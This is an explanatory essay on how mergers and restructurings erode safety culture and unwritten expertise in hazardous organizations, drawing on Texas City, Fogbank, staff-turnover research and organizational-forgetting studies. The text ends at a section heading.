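# What mergers do to safety culture and institutional knowledge in hazardous organizations

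## Safety culture, unwritten knowledge and what a merger changes

Mergers, restructurings and privatizations change who owns a hazardous operation, who works in it and how much money goes to safety. Investigators have linked several major accidents in refining, rail and aviation to such changes. AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now merge and reorganize their safety teams too, and people who worry about those labs have looked to older industries for evidence.

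### What safety culture means

The term safety culture comes from the review of the April 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl, a Soviet nuclear plant. The operators had put the reactor into a dangerously unstable state. But according to *Chernobyl*, a retrospective by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, nobody had told their organization how hazardous this type of reactor became at low power. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term that year. The group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, that make safety an overriding priority, so that safety issues at a nuclear plant "receive the attention warranted by their significance". In plain terms, safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organization treats hazards, including whether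 people report bad news and whether anyone acts on it.

The group divided safety culture into a framework, which management builds, and the response of the staff who work within it. The framework includes clear lines of responsibility, enough experienced people to do safety work without rushing, and, in a large organization, an independent unit that scrutinizes safety and reports to senior management. All of this appears on an organization chart or in a budget, where a new owner can change it quickly. The staff's response, which the group described as a questioning attitude and a sense of accountability, takes longer to build and does not appear in the accounts.

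James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, thought the IAEA's definition described an ideal but not how to reach it. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, proposed parts that managers could build. In a reporting culture, people are willing to report their own errors and near-misses. This requires a just culture, in which they trust that they won't be punished for honest reports and know which acts will still be punished. In a learning culture, the organization draws the right conclusions from the reports and carries out reforms. In a flexible culture, control passes to the experts on the spot during an emergency. Together these produce an informed culture, in which the people who run the system know its current hazards. Reason equated this with a safety culture.

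British Airways encouraged its crews to report incidents by promising to discipline those who did only in rare cases where no reasonably prudent employee would have acted as they had. The rate of reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995, while the number in the most serious risk categories fell by two-thirds between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995. Reason gave no comparison with other airlines, and part of the rise may only reflect crews getting used to a new scheme. A promise like this depends on the managers who made it, so after a takeover crews have to decide whether the new managers will keep it. The aviation specialists whom Reason quoted thought that disciplining a single reporter could stop the reports.

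Scholars disagree about whether culture is something an organization has, which managers can change, or something it is, which emerges from the values of everyone in it. Reason favored the first view, arguing that adults' values hardly ever change on demand, whereas shared practices depend on structures and systems. If he was right, a reorganization that changes structures will also change daily practice, whether or not anybody intended it.

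It is much less certain how much of an organization's safety record comes from its culture. In 1995 the risk to passengers varied by a factor of 42 between the world's airlines. Reason attributed most of that variation to safety culture, but he gave no calculation separating its effect from that of national wealth or company resources. Cultural explanations can also be circular, because investigators may infer a poor culture from an accident and then use that culture to explain the accident. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), a study of Norwegian petroleum investigations, warned that using the word "culture" can end the search for causes too early.

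### Process safety and personal safety

Process safety means preventing rare, large accidents such as explosions and toxic releases. Personal safety means preventing common individual injuries such as falls, and companies usually measure it by injury rates.

A refinery's injury rate does not show whether one of its towers might overfill and release a cloud of flammable vapor. Its workers may wear their harnesses, hold the handrail and go two years without losing a working day to injury, while its operators have learned to start a unit without trusting a tower level gauge that sticks. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people and injured 180 according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), made this distinction between personal safety and process safety famous. Carolyn Merritt, a former chair of the board, said in Oil & Gas Journal's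 *Corporate culture key to safety performance* (2007) that BP had responded to internal warnings by emphasizing personal safety more and pushing to cut lost-time injuries.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Institutional knowledge is what an organization knows as a whole, held in its documents, routines and people. Documents survive a change of owner fairly easily. Much of the rest is tacit knowledge, know-how that people use but have not written down and often cannot fully write down.

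The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell," and his first example was riding a bicycle. Riders rely on many small muscular acts while attending to the ride as a whole. If they turn their full attention to the separate acts, they can no longer ride, which is one reason they cannot list them. Polanyi found the same structure in expert judgment. Medical students can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but the list is useless until they learn to apply it at the bedside. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated, and he recognized the man only from a film of him walking.

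Polanyi wrote about individual skill and perception, not companies, but his ideas extend easily to a refinery, where an operator may hear that a compressor is running badly long before being able to explain how. He accepted that careful study can recover some elements of a skill, but thought the recovery always incomplete because the learner must still discover the knack of combining them.

Some unwritten knowledge is easier to save because staff could describe it but never have. *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), warns that most sites depend on skills, relationships and activities that appear in no record, and that a reorganization destroys them unless someone asks the people involved. Sometimes one person is the main source of knowledge on a safety matter. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's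 *Managing and Regulating Organisational Change in Nuclear Installations* (2004) describes how some nuclear regulators expect operators to identify such people in advance and plan for losing them.

Members of a group also know who knows what. Each member remembers some things in detail and remembers whom to ask about the rest. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this transactive memory; shared team memory is a plainer term. Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, tested what happens when an outsider rearranges such a system. They recruited 59 dating couples, kept some together and re-paired others with strangers. Each pair studied 64 sentences on topics such as food, history and television, without talking and expecting to be tested together. The experimenters told some pairs who should remember which topics. Each pair's score was the number of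 items at least one partner recalled.

Left to themselves, couples recalled 31.40 items on average and strangers 27.64. The imposed division raised the average to 30.14 for strangers, who had no system of their own, but lowered it to 23.75 for couples, who already had one.

The experiment tested student couples in a single short session and divided the topics arbitrarily, whereas merger planners usually have reasons for moving a task. Wegner and colleagues also expected that couples could learn a new arrangement in time. Later researchers extended the idea from couples to work groups, and Lewis and Herndon (2011) judged the evidence compelling that this kind of group memory affects performance. The experiment suggests how a sensible new organization chart can make an experienced team perform worse for a while, even if nobody leaves.

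### Mergers, restructurings and privatizations

A merger brings two organizations under one owner, but its legal form varies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Preliminary Impact Assessment of Nuclear Industry Consolidation on NRC Oversight* (2001) lists corporate mergers, asset transfers and outright purchases in the wave of consolidation that electricity deregulation set off among American nuclear plants. The form can matter for safety. A company that buys another whole normally acquires its central engineers along with its plants, whereas when a company buys a single plant, the people who understood the design may still work for the seller. After any merger, somebody also has to reconcile two sets of procedures and two ideas of what is normal.

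A restructuring is a large change of departments, staffing or reporting lines without a change of owner. HPOG's *Organisational change*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, lists the usual kinds as cutting staff, outsourcing, giving one person several jobs and removing layers of management. Restructurings attract less outside attention than mergers and can be just as dangerous. In 1992 a fire at the Hickson & Welch chemical works in Castleford, England, killed five employees while workers were cleaning a vessel that held potentially unstable sludge. According to the HSE, a recent reorganization had left the job to inexperienced team leaders, who reported to an overworked area manager.

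Privatization transfers a state-owned operation to private owners and often splits it into several companies. The split can matter as much as the sale, because two departments that used to settle a problem by telephone become a customer and a contractor, and the customer must keep enough expertise to judge the contractor's work. Nuclear regulators call this "intelligent customer" capability, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists its loss among the risks of outsourcing.

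The categories overlap in practice. Most mergers lead to a restructuring, and a privatized company can later merge.

### From announcement to integration

After two companies announce a merger, each still has its own owners, budget and rules, and competition law generally prevents them from operating as one. But staff begin to wonder about their jobs, and those with the best offers elsewhere can leave first, while managers have a deal to complete. The HSE observed that objectivity suffers in such periods because of enthusiasm for the plan, pressure from a parent company or overwork. Regulators may have a say at this stage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, must approve the transfer of a reactor license before it takes effect.

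Legal responsibility and control of the budget can move overnight at closing, the date on which ownership passes, while the same shift keeps reading the same instruments in the control room. The first change to reach the site is often a new set of targets. Merritt thought a company's real culture lies in its bonuses and promotions, and a new owner can change both well before it changes any procedure.

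The two organizations then combine their staff, systems and rules, a process called integration that can last for years. Departments merge, duplicate posts disappear, and the safety function (the staff whose job is to find hazards and challenge unsafe decisions) may get a new manager or a smaller budget. Merritt said that a person who bypasses a safeguard makes a hole in one layer of protection, and thought that combining departments and cutting budgets could remove whole layers.

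Workload tends to rise during integration. The HSE advised that even a change meant to reduce the workforce usually creates extra work in the transition, because somebody has to write new procedures, train people and cover for those in training. A company that cuts jobs early to save money therefore loses experienced people when it needs them most.

### Measuring safety culture, and why harm shows late

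To know whether a merger has damaged safety culture, someone has to measure the culture before and after. Staff surveys are the usual way to do this, but they have a poor record as predictors.

In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared a 2003 survey on Snorre A, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, with the investigations of a blowout there a year later. Gas engulfed the platform but did not ignite, and about 35 people stayed aboard to regain control of the well (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008). The investigators' findings about the platform were nearly the opposite of the survey's.

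Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, found much the same in a Dutch air force helicopter squadron. Survey respondents chose between detailed descriptions of daily practice, each matching a level of maturity. The survey rated the squadron as very mature in balancing safety against the mission and in handling rule-breaking. A few weeks later, one of its helicopters struck a light post with its rotor while taxiing, and accident investigators identified those same two matters as causes.

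The phrase "inversely predict" in the title is too strong. Each study rests on one accident, only 31 of the squadron's 76 members responded, and 32% of those chose a description in which crews also broke rules for operational advantage, so the survey did give some warning. A more modest reading is that surveys measure what people believe about their workplace, and a group used to a shortcut will not report it as a problem. Interviews can help. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2017) found that interview results differed from questionnaire results at the Norwegian rail administration, and concluded that questionnaires alone were insufficient.

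Audits compare an organization with a written standard. They can find a missing procedure or an overdue inspection, but they are less able to detect whether people think about a procedure as they follow it. They also help only if someone acts on the findings. Merritt said that at the sites her board investigated, most audits had either led to no response or correction, or had missed problems that were building toward a catastrophe.

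Companies also track indicators. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as injuries, leaks and fires. Leading indicators measure how well an organization controls its risks. The HSE suggests tracking overtime, maintenance backlogs and the quality of maintenance, starting before the change to give a baseline. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency adds the share of maintenance jobs done right the first time, and cautions that general indicators may not be sensitive enough to detect the effects of a particular change. The value of a leading indicator also depends on how well the company has identified what could go wrong. Overtime figures, for example, won't show the danger created when the only engineer who understood a relief valve leaves.

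Lagging indicators fail simply because large accidents are rare. Suppose a plant has one chance in a thousand each year of a major explosion, and a badly run merger triples it. The chance of an explosion within five years rises from about 0.5% to about 1.5%. In more than 98 cases out of 100, the merged plant goes five years without an explosion, and its managers can point to a clean record. NASA's managers had such a record before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. By Merritt's count, 107 earlier shuttle launches had shed material without disaster.

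Meanwhile, the weaknesses can accumulate. Sugden, in a conference paper for chemical engineers, describes the theory that latent faults, each too slight to cause alarm, eventually combine to cause an accident. The HSE advises companies to plan reviews because the effects of a change may not appear for six months to a year. The nuclear agency expects some effects to stay hidden for much longer and to mix with those of later changes. By the time an accident happens, the plant may have been reorganized twice more, and investigators have to work out which changes contributed.

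## How knowledge is lost when experienced people leave, and how it can be kept

People begin to leave within months of a merger, but an accident that the merger helped to cause may not happen until years later. Departures are also much easier to count than accidents.

### Who leaves after an acquisition

The best counts of how many people leave after an acquisition come from technology start-ups, where the buyer often wants the staff as much as the product. *Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020) used US Census Bureau records that link workers to employers to study 3,700 purchases of high-tech start-ups between 1990 and 2011. Kim compared the employees who came with each start-up to the buyer's regular hires from the same year. By the year after the deal, 34% of the acquired employees had left, compared with 12% of the regular hires. Somers's article for MIT's business school, *Your acquired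 hires are leaving. Here's why*, gives the first figure as 33% because it describes an earlier draft of the paper.

Matching the two groups on pay, age and gender did not change the first-year gap of about 22 percentage points. The gap narrowed to 9 points by the third year, when about half of the ordinary hires had also left.

Kim's figures leave out the founders, the earliest employees, and the roughly 10% of acquired workers who did not stay with the buyer for two quarters. Including that 10% suggests that a buyer loses about 40% of the ordinary staff within a year or so.

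Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, also found much higher turnover among acquired staff. They used more than 30 million resumes and data on two decades of acquisitions of venture-backed companies.

Kim argues that acquired employees leave because they never chose their new employer. An ordinary hire weighs the bureaucracy against the salary before signing, but most start-up employees learn of a sale only after the founders and investors have agreed to it. To test this, Kim compared where people who had previously left each start-up and its buyer had gone, and counted the deal as a mismatch if more of the start-up's leavers had joined young companies. A mismatch raised first-year departures among acquired employees by about 8 percentage points and had almost no effect on ordinary hires.

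The records do not separate people who quit from people whom the buyer dismissed. Kim found no large difference between the two groups the study compared in how often leavers became unemployed. If buyers had taken the technology and dismissed the staff, departures would have been higher at start-ups with patents, but they were not. An engineer takes the same knowledge away whether dismissed or resigning, but the remedies differ because a retention bonus does not keep people the buyer is laying off.

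In the first year, acquired employees in the top quarter of the buyer's pay scale were no more likely to leave than other acquired staff. From the second year, they were more likely to leave, by about 2.6 points. Kim suspected that they were waiting for their shares to vest, but could not see the contracts.

The 34% does not apply directly to a refinery or a railroad. The typical start-up in the sample had about 42 employees, many of them in computing or consulting, who could find another job in the same city. A control-room operator may have a pension, a house nearby and only one possible employer within driving distance. In *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, the published version of the research, Kim (2024) also found a smaller gap among employees who had been with the start-up longer. In hazardous plants, long-serving employees usually know the most.

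But the comparison with ordinary hires may understate the loss of knowledge. New hires are among the employees most likely to leave any company, and they have little local knowledge to take with them. It would be better to compare the team's departures with how many of the same people would have left if nobody had bought the company, but census data cannot show that.

### What goes with them

John Richter had 42 warheads to his credit when he retired from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, in the late 1990s. *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How* (Fialka, 2000) notes that China had built and tested 45 in its whole history. The laboratory kept its files on Richter's warheads, but it could no longer ask him which results had surprised him or which shortcuts he had considered and rejected.

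The loss usually happens in stages. An engineer leaves, and a colleague takes over the title, the inbox and the procedures. People in other departments who used to call the engineer about an odd reading now have to find out who else might know, and some stop asking. The documents are still on the server, but the colleague can't tell which drawings are out of date, or which rules were written after a near-miss in 1998 and which were copied from a form. The plant still runs normally because routine operation doesn't require what the engineer knew.

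Departures also affect the people who stay. Moon, Bergemann and colleagues (2023) studied staffing and output in a consumer electronics supply chain and found that turnover weakened assembly-line coworkers' relationships and knowledge sharing, which made it harder for them to coordinate. Wegner and colleagues saw a similar effect in the couples they studied.

### How fast organizations forget

Economists have tried to put a rate on this kind of loss. They start from the learning curve: the more units a factory has built, the less labor each new one takes. In the older version of the model, experience is simply the total number of units built so far, and it never fades. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple changed that in a 1990 study of the Liberty ships, the cargo vessels that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. In their version,

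experience this month = d × experience last month + last month's output

where d is the fraction of experience that survives a month. If d equals 1, the yard forgets nothing. If d is 0.9 and the yard stops building, it has 90% of its experience after one month, 81% after two and 28% after a year.

Early researchers estimated that Liberty shipbuilders lost 15% to 25% of their knowledge a month, according to a summary by the physicist César Hidalgo that the blogger kingcnut relays in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. Later researchers found much slower forgetting. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records from the National Archives, allowed for changes in the mix of ships, and concluded that the rate was much smaller than earlier reported and "may well be zero". Hidalgo's summary, however, gives Thompson's range as 3% to 6% a month.

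Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, estimated d for the L-1011, a wide-body airliner that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984.

| Estimate | Share of experience kept each month | Share left after a year without production |
|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, Liberty ships | 75–85% | 3–14% |
| Thompson, Liberty ships | 94–97%, possibly 100% | 48–69%, possibly 100% |
| Benkard, L-1011 | 96% | 61% |

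Lockheed's output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year, which made its records useful for testing whether experience fades. The 112th plane took about a sixth as much labor as the first. Labor per plane then rose, although Lockheed was still building planes and should still have been learning. A model without forgetting could not account for the rise. When Benkard added forgetting to the model, the unexplained variation fell by more than three-quarters.

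Benkard also estimated that each doubling of experience cut the labor per plane by 35% to 40%. With a d of 0.96, this implies that a year without production would raise the labor needed for the next plane by around 40%.

Part of Benkard's explanation applies directly to restructurings. Lockheed's union contract let senior workers move into better jobs as they opened up and displace junior workers during layoffs. One vacancy could set off as many as ten moves, and each person who moved had to learn a new task. An organization can therefore lose a good deal of know-how even when most of its people stay.

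Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski thought that Benkard had mistaken other troubles for forgetting. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) describes how they added strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft to a model of the MD-80, a McDonnell Douglas airliner, and found that these explained its rising costs without any forgetting. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had been economists at McDonnell Douglas and knew its production line well. When the model was applied to Lockheed's L-1011, forgetting played a much smaller role than in Benkard's account, but they had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and used a substitute measure. Benkard had tested for the effect of the 1977 strike and found none that could explain the rise at Lockheed.

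Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal, but strikes are a limited test of whether knowledge is lost when people leave, because strikers come back and their managers never left. *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (Brachet and David, 2011) used data on ambulance companies and their crews to separate the effect of staff departures from the fading of individual skills. Departures accounted for twice as much forgetting. Turnover is therefore the thing to watch after a merger, even if the overall rate of forgetting is closer to Thompson's figure than to the first estimates.

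The shipyard and aircraft estimates all measure productivity, mostly in hours of labor, rather than safety. A yard can become slower without becoming more dangerous. The more worrying case is a yard that becomes more dangerous while productivity holds up, which can happen because daily production gives people constant practice at common tasks and almost none at handling a rare emergency. A plant could keep its output steady through a merger while losing the knowledge of what to do when a cooling pump fails, and that loss would not appear in a learning curve.

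### Fogbank

The American nuclear weapons industry has documented in unusual detail how it lost the knowledge needed to make Fogbank, a code-named classified material used in some American nuclear warheads. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s, then stopped, and later dismantled the production facilities except for a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, decided to make Fogbank again to extend the life of the W76, a submarine-launched warhead.

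By then, almost everyone with expertise in making Fogbank had retired or left, and the NNSA had kept few records of the process, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. The NNSA recognized the danger and planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for practice, use the pilot plant in the meantime to relearn the process, and consider a substitute material.

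The agency did none of these things fully. The new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for practice. The agency stopped work at the pilot plant in 2003, when it moved the money to other warheads, and didn't resume until 2004. It put off developing a substitute until 2007, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again and partly because the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests. A review of an earlier warhead program had already warned the agency that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

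In March 2007 the NNSA found problems in its final batches of Fogbank. The problems delayed the first refurbished warhead from September 2007 to September 2008 and cost $69 million. Of that, $22 million was spent on fixing Fogbank production and $23 million on the substitute. The other $24 million kept the assembly plant in Texas on standby, which included maintaining the skills of technicians who had no warheads to assemble.

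TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, drawing on a 2009 article in the Los Alamos laboratory's weapons journal, reports that the trouble arose because the new material was too pure. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the new plant made a purer material than the old one. The warhead needed the impurity, so engineers had to change the process to put it back.

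Perhaps nobody in the 1980s knew that the impurity mattered. If so, even complete interviews with the retiring staff would have missed it, because the old equipment and habits just happened to work. Keeping a small production line running would have preserved them without anyone having to understand why they worked.

In questions and answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe. It said that it had met the usual difficulties of starting a complex process from scratch, but conceded that retirements had complicated the work. The agency was answering public criticism, and if it had known everything it needed to, it probably would not have made the material too pure. Still, GAO blamed poor management of a risk that the agency had identified seven years earlier, rather than lost knowledge alone,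 and noted that the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the delay in the warhead.

A plant closure and a wave of retirements, not a merger, caused this loss. It delayed a warhead but did not cause an explosion. The agency found the bad batches before they went into a weapon. Operators who have forgotten a hazard may have no such inspection to catch a mistake before it does harm.

### Can a technology be forgotten altogether?

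In a 1995 article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could be partly "uninvented" if experienced designers retired without successors. A country that wanted new warheads, they argued, would then have to reinvent much of the craft. MacKenzie and Spinardi had interviewed warhead designers, who told them that equations and computer codes were not enough to design a weapon. Designers also needed judgment, for example about how far a new design could depart from one that had worked. They acquired it by working beside older designers and by seeing their predictions succeed or fail in nuclear tests, which the United States stopped in 1992.

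An experiment from the 1960s is some evidence against this view. The Livermore laboratory asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources, and within about three years they had a credible design. But they never had to build it, and the problems with Fogbank arose in production.

The weapons laboratories also did not decline after 1992. They turned to computer simulation and laboratory experiments, and kept recruiting and training people. A working community can replace its members even when its methods change, although MacKenzie and Spinardi had worried that a generation would go unreplaced.

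NukeWatch, a campaign group that favors disarmament, draws a different lesson from Fogbank in *Curating the Stockpile*. Supporters of new warhead designs had cited the lost material and the shrinking workforce as reasons the old warheads could not last. NukeWatch replied that production resumed once the agency put some emphasis on it. The group has a political interest in that conclusion, as the laboratories had in the opposite one, but the agency was making Fogbank successfully by 2008, which supports NukeWatch's account.

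Organizations usually regain lost knowledge, but relearning it can be slow, expensive or dangerous. For Fogbank, it took several years and cost tens of millions of dollars. A weapons program can wait while its engineers relearn a process, but a refinery usually keeps running, so its operators may rediscover a forgotten hazard through an accident.

### Fifty hazards and two people

When only a few people understand a hazard, the loss of knowledge can rise faster than the rate at which people leave. Suppose a plant has 50 hazards that are not fully written down, and two people understand each one. The plant loses its understanding of a hazard only if both leave. If each person has a 33% chance of leaving within a year, roughly the rate among Kim's acquired employees, and their decisions are independent, the chance that both leave is 0.33 × 0.33, or about 11%. The plant would then lose its understanding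 of about 5 of the 50 hazards on average. At the ordinary hires' rate of 12%, the chance that both leave is about 1.4%, and the average loss is 0.7 of a hazard. A leaving rate less than three times as high therefore produces more than seven times the loss.

But people who work together often leave together. A respected manager may resign and take half the team, or a new owner may move the office to another city or offer early retirement to everyone over 55. Suppose that in some share of the pairs the two people stay or leave together, while in the rest they decide independently.

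| Pairs that stay or go together | Hazards lost at a 12% leaving rate | Hazards lost at a 33% leaving rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Half | 3.4 | 11.0 |
| All | 6.0 | 16.5 |

If the two people who share a piece of knowledge always leave together, the second gives no protection, and neither would a third from the same group. A backup gives much more protection if that person works on another shift or at another site, or reports to a different manager.

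The averages don't show two further problems. In the independent case with a 33% leaving rate, another 22 hazards end the year with only one person who understands them, though they look safe on an organization chart. If the same two people understand all 50 hazards, the average loss is still 5.4, but the plant has an 89% chance of losing none and an 11% chance that both people leave and it loses its knowledge of all 50.

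The figures are illustrative, and the example leaves out that people can understand a hazard partially and that colleagues learn from one another. It also assumes that nobody trains a replacement, the assumption that a company can most easily change.

### Keeping people, and keeping what they know

**Retention pay.** Buyers of start-ups commonly offer shares that vest over three or four years, often with none vesting in the first year. The high earners in Kim's study began to leave at a higher rate in the second year, which suggests that such payments postpone departures more than they prevent them. The delay can still be worth the money if the company uses it to pass on what those people know. A bonus that depends only on staying gives an engineer no reason to teach anyone, so a company worried about hazards could tie part of it to training a successor.

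Other conditions may matter as much as pay. In the published version of the research, Kim found a smaller turnover gap where the founders stayed and where the buyer kept the start-up as a separate unit. In *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition*, Kim (2024) adds forced relocation as another factor in retention. *Acqui-hires*, a study of start-ups bought for their people, found that founders left early when the buyer integrated the team in a way that did not suit the team's kind of know-how.

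These findings don't prove that keeping an acquired team separate makes people stay, because buyers probably leave alone the teams that were already working well. They do suggest that a buyer should know which managers the experienced staff would follow if those managers left. A buyer's experience with acquisitions also seems to help retain staff. Among companies that bought several start-ups, Kim found that each earlier purchase was associated with about one point less turnover in mismatched deals.

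In an overlap period, the outgoing expert and the successor do the job side by side for some weeks or months. This suits tacit knowledge, because the successor can watch what the expert notices and ask about it at the time. However, rare events may not occur during the overlap. If a certain upset happens about once every two years, a three-month overlap has a 12% chance of including one, and a full year has a 39% chance. Planners can reduce this problem by timing the overlap to cover a scheduled shutdown and restart, or by rehearsing old incidents with the person who handled them. There is little controlled evidence on how long an overlap should last.

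An apprenticeship extends the overlap between expert and learner over years and lets the learner do real work under supervision. The medical students Polanyi describes and the warhead designers MacKenzie and Spinardi studied both learned this way. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to preserving and sharing knowledge, including the work of its research archive, changes to weapons training and a new way to train accelerator physicists. The laboratory is describing its own programs in this issue and does not test whether they work.

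Better evidence that practice matters comes from the Fogbank pilot plant. When the NNSA paid for more work there in 2004, staff discovered that certain techniques strongly affected the product's quality, which they had not learned from the records alone. GAO thought the agency had done less of this work than planned and so missed chances to learn more.

A buyer may send its own experienced engineers to the plant to save time. They will help, but their experience may only partly carry over. By Benkard's figures, only about 70% of Lockheed's experience with earlier L-1011 models carried over when it introduced a shorter version in the same factories. Two refineries with different histories probably have less in common than two versions of one airplane.

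A company can't give every employee an apprentice, so it has to choose which posts to plan for. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company that runs nuclear plants, devised a method for this, and the IAEA passed it on to other nuclear operators in a 2006 guide to the risk of knowledge loss. Managers score each post from 1 to 5 on how soon the holder is likely to leave, with 5 for a departure expected within about a year. They also score it from 1 to 5 on how important and hard to replace the holder's knowledge is, with 5 for critical knowledge that nobody else has and nobody has written down. They then multiply the two scores, and a post that gets 20 or more out of 25 needs an immediate plan with dates. The plan may include hiring a successor early, interviewing the holder, arranging an overlap between the two, or redesigning the job so that the knowledge is no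 longer necessary.

The method is inexpensive, and it makes managers ask about knowledge before people leave. Published accounts mostly explain how to use it and provide little evidence on whether plants that score their posts lose less knowledge than plants that do not.

It also suits retirements better than mergers. A 45-year-old engineer with unique knowledge of a reactor's cooling system scores 1 for likelihood of leaving and 5 for importance, which multiply to 5, in the lowest band. When the company announces a merger, the likelihood may jump to 4 and the result to 20, but only if somebody promptly redoes the scoring. Scoring posts one at a time also misses group departures. Two people can both score low because each is the other's backup, even though both would follow the same manager to a competitor. To catch this, the company also has to list its hazards and name the people who understand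 each one.

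## How BP's merger with Amoco weakened process safety at Texas City

A company can also lose control of a hazard it has documented. Amoco first issued a safety standard in 1977 that banned new equipment of the kind that later released the fuel at Texas City and required its refineries to phase out existing units. BP took over the refinery when it merged with Amoco on December 31, 1998. The refinery was still using this equipment when the fuel was released in March 2005.

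### The explosion

On the morning of March 23, 2005, operators were restarting a unit that makes high-octane ingredients for gasoline. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower while the valve that should have drained it stayed closed. A faulty gauge showed the liquid level below nine feet and falling. The actual level at about 1 p.m. was 158 feet, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

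The tower overflowed, and its relief valves sent the liquid to a blowdown drum, a tank meant to catch such releases. The drum vented to the open air through a 113-foot stack. Most refineries use a flare instead, which burns the vapor before it can form a cloud. When the drum also overfilled, about 7,600 gallons shot out of the stack in under two minutes, an amount the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) described as nearly a full tanker truck. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapor. The explosion killed 15 contractors, all in or near work trailers that stood as close as 121 feet to the drum, and injured 180 people. Financial losses exceeded $1.5 billion.

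### Process safety moves down the organization

Before the merger, Amoco had a process safety group in Chicago that reported to a senior vice president and wrote standards for the refineries. BP was more decentralized. Its business unit leaders agreed to targets and had wide freedom in how to meet them. The merged company created about 120 new business units, including the Texas City refinery.

BP disbanded the Chicago group and moved its work to London, where a single adviser handled it. The former Amoco refineries kept using Amoco's engineering specifications, but nobody issued or updated them anymore. Voluntary committees with members from each refinery replaced the formal organization, and according to the CSB they did little more than share good practice informally.

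Reporting lines for the refinery's own process safety staff also changed. In 2000 they began reporting to the manager of engineering and inspection instead of the chair of the refinery's process safety committee. In 2001 BP combined the refinery with four nearby chemical plants and put process safety into a shared services group with human resources and information technology. In 2004 it broke up the combined site and moved process safety into the refinery's health and safety department. At that point the process safety group had a manager and four coordinators, who oversaw the safety reviews for 1,500 to 2,000 changes to the plant each year.

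After the explosion, BP appointed the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) to examine safety at its five US refineries. The panel was chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker and is usually called the Baker Panel. It thought that BP's structure had produced "a number of weak process safety voices" (quoted by the CSB) that could not influence strategic decisions. BP paid for the panel, which makes its criticism more credible. But the panel did not investigate what caused the explosion, so its findings describe only the company in which it happened.

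### The 25% cut

In 1999 BP's chief executive told the newly merged company to cut its cash costs for 2001 to at least 25% below their 1998 level. The head of refining told his managers to treat the target as a directive. The leader of one refinery thought the cut would be unsafe after those of earlier years and refused to make it in full. Texas City cut its fixed costs, which included pay, training and routine maintenance, by 23% between 1998 and 1999.

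The refinery cut inspection staff, fire drills, safety committee meetings and its central training organization. Capital spending to keep the plant running safely and to comply with safety law fell by $33 million, or 45%, in a year.

BP also combined two control-board jobs into one, so one operator watched two groups of equipment, and later gave that operator a third group. According to BP's assessment, routine work on all three took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift. On the day of the explosion, the operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 consecutive days and also had to manage the startup.

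The lack of a second operator is the most direct link between the merger and the explosion. A second operator would have had more time to notice that liquid was going into the tower and none was coming out. The extra time might not have been enough, because the gauge was wrong and the control system showed the two flows on separate screens.

BP had formally reviewed this change. Reviewers recommended in 1999 that a second operator be present for startups, and in 2001 they asked that the rule also cover the third unit. The refinery brought in a second operator only for certain steps, which did not include filling the tower. The supervisor who knew the unit left that morning for a family emergency, and nobody with experience of it took over. A second supervisor on shift had spent 25 years at the neighboring chemical plant and had little technical knowledge of this unit.

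The department that trained operators at the refinery and its sister plants shrank from 28 staff and a $2.8 million budget in 1998 to eight staff and half that budget by 2004. It replaced much of its classroom teaching with computer lessons, which are better for memorizing facts than for learning to diagnose unusual faults. From 2000, the trainers also pressed for simulators so that operators could practice rare events such as a startup going wrong, but managers turned them down because of the cost. After the accident, the head of the department wrote that the money the explosion would cost could have bought several simulators for every unit at the refinery.

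### Nine plant managers

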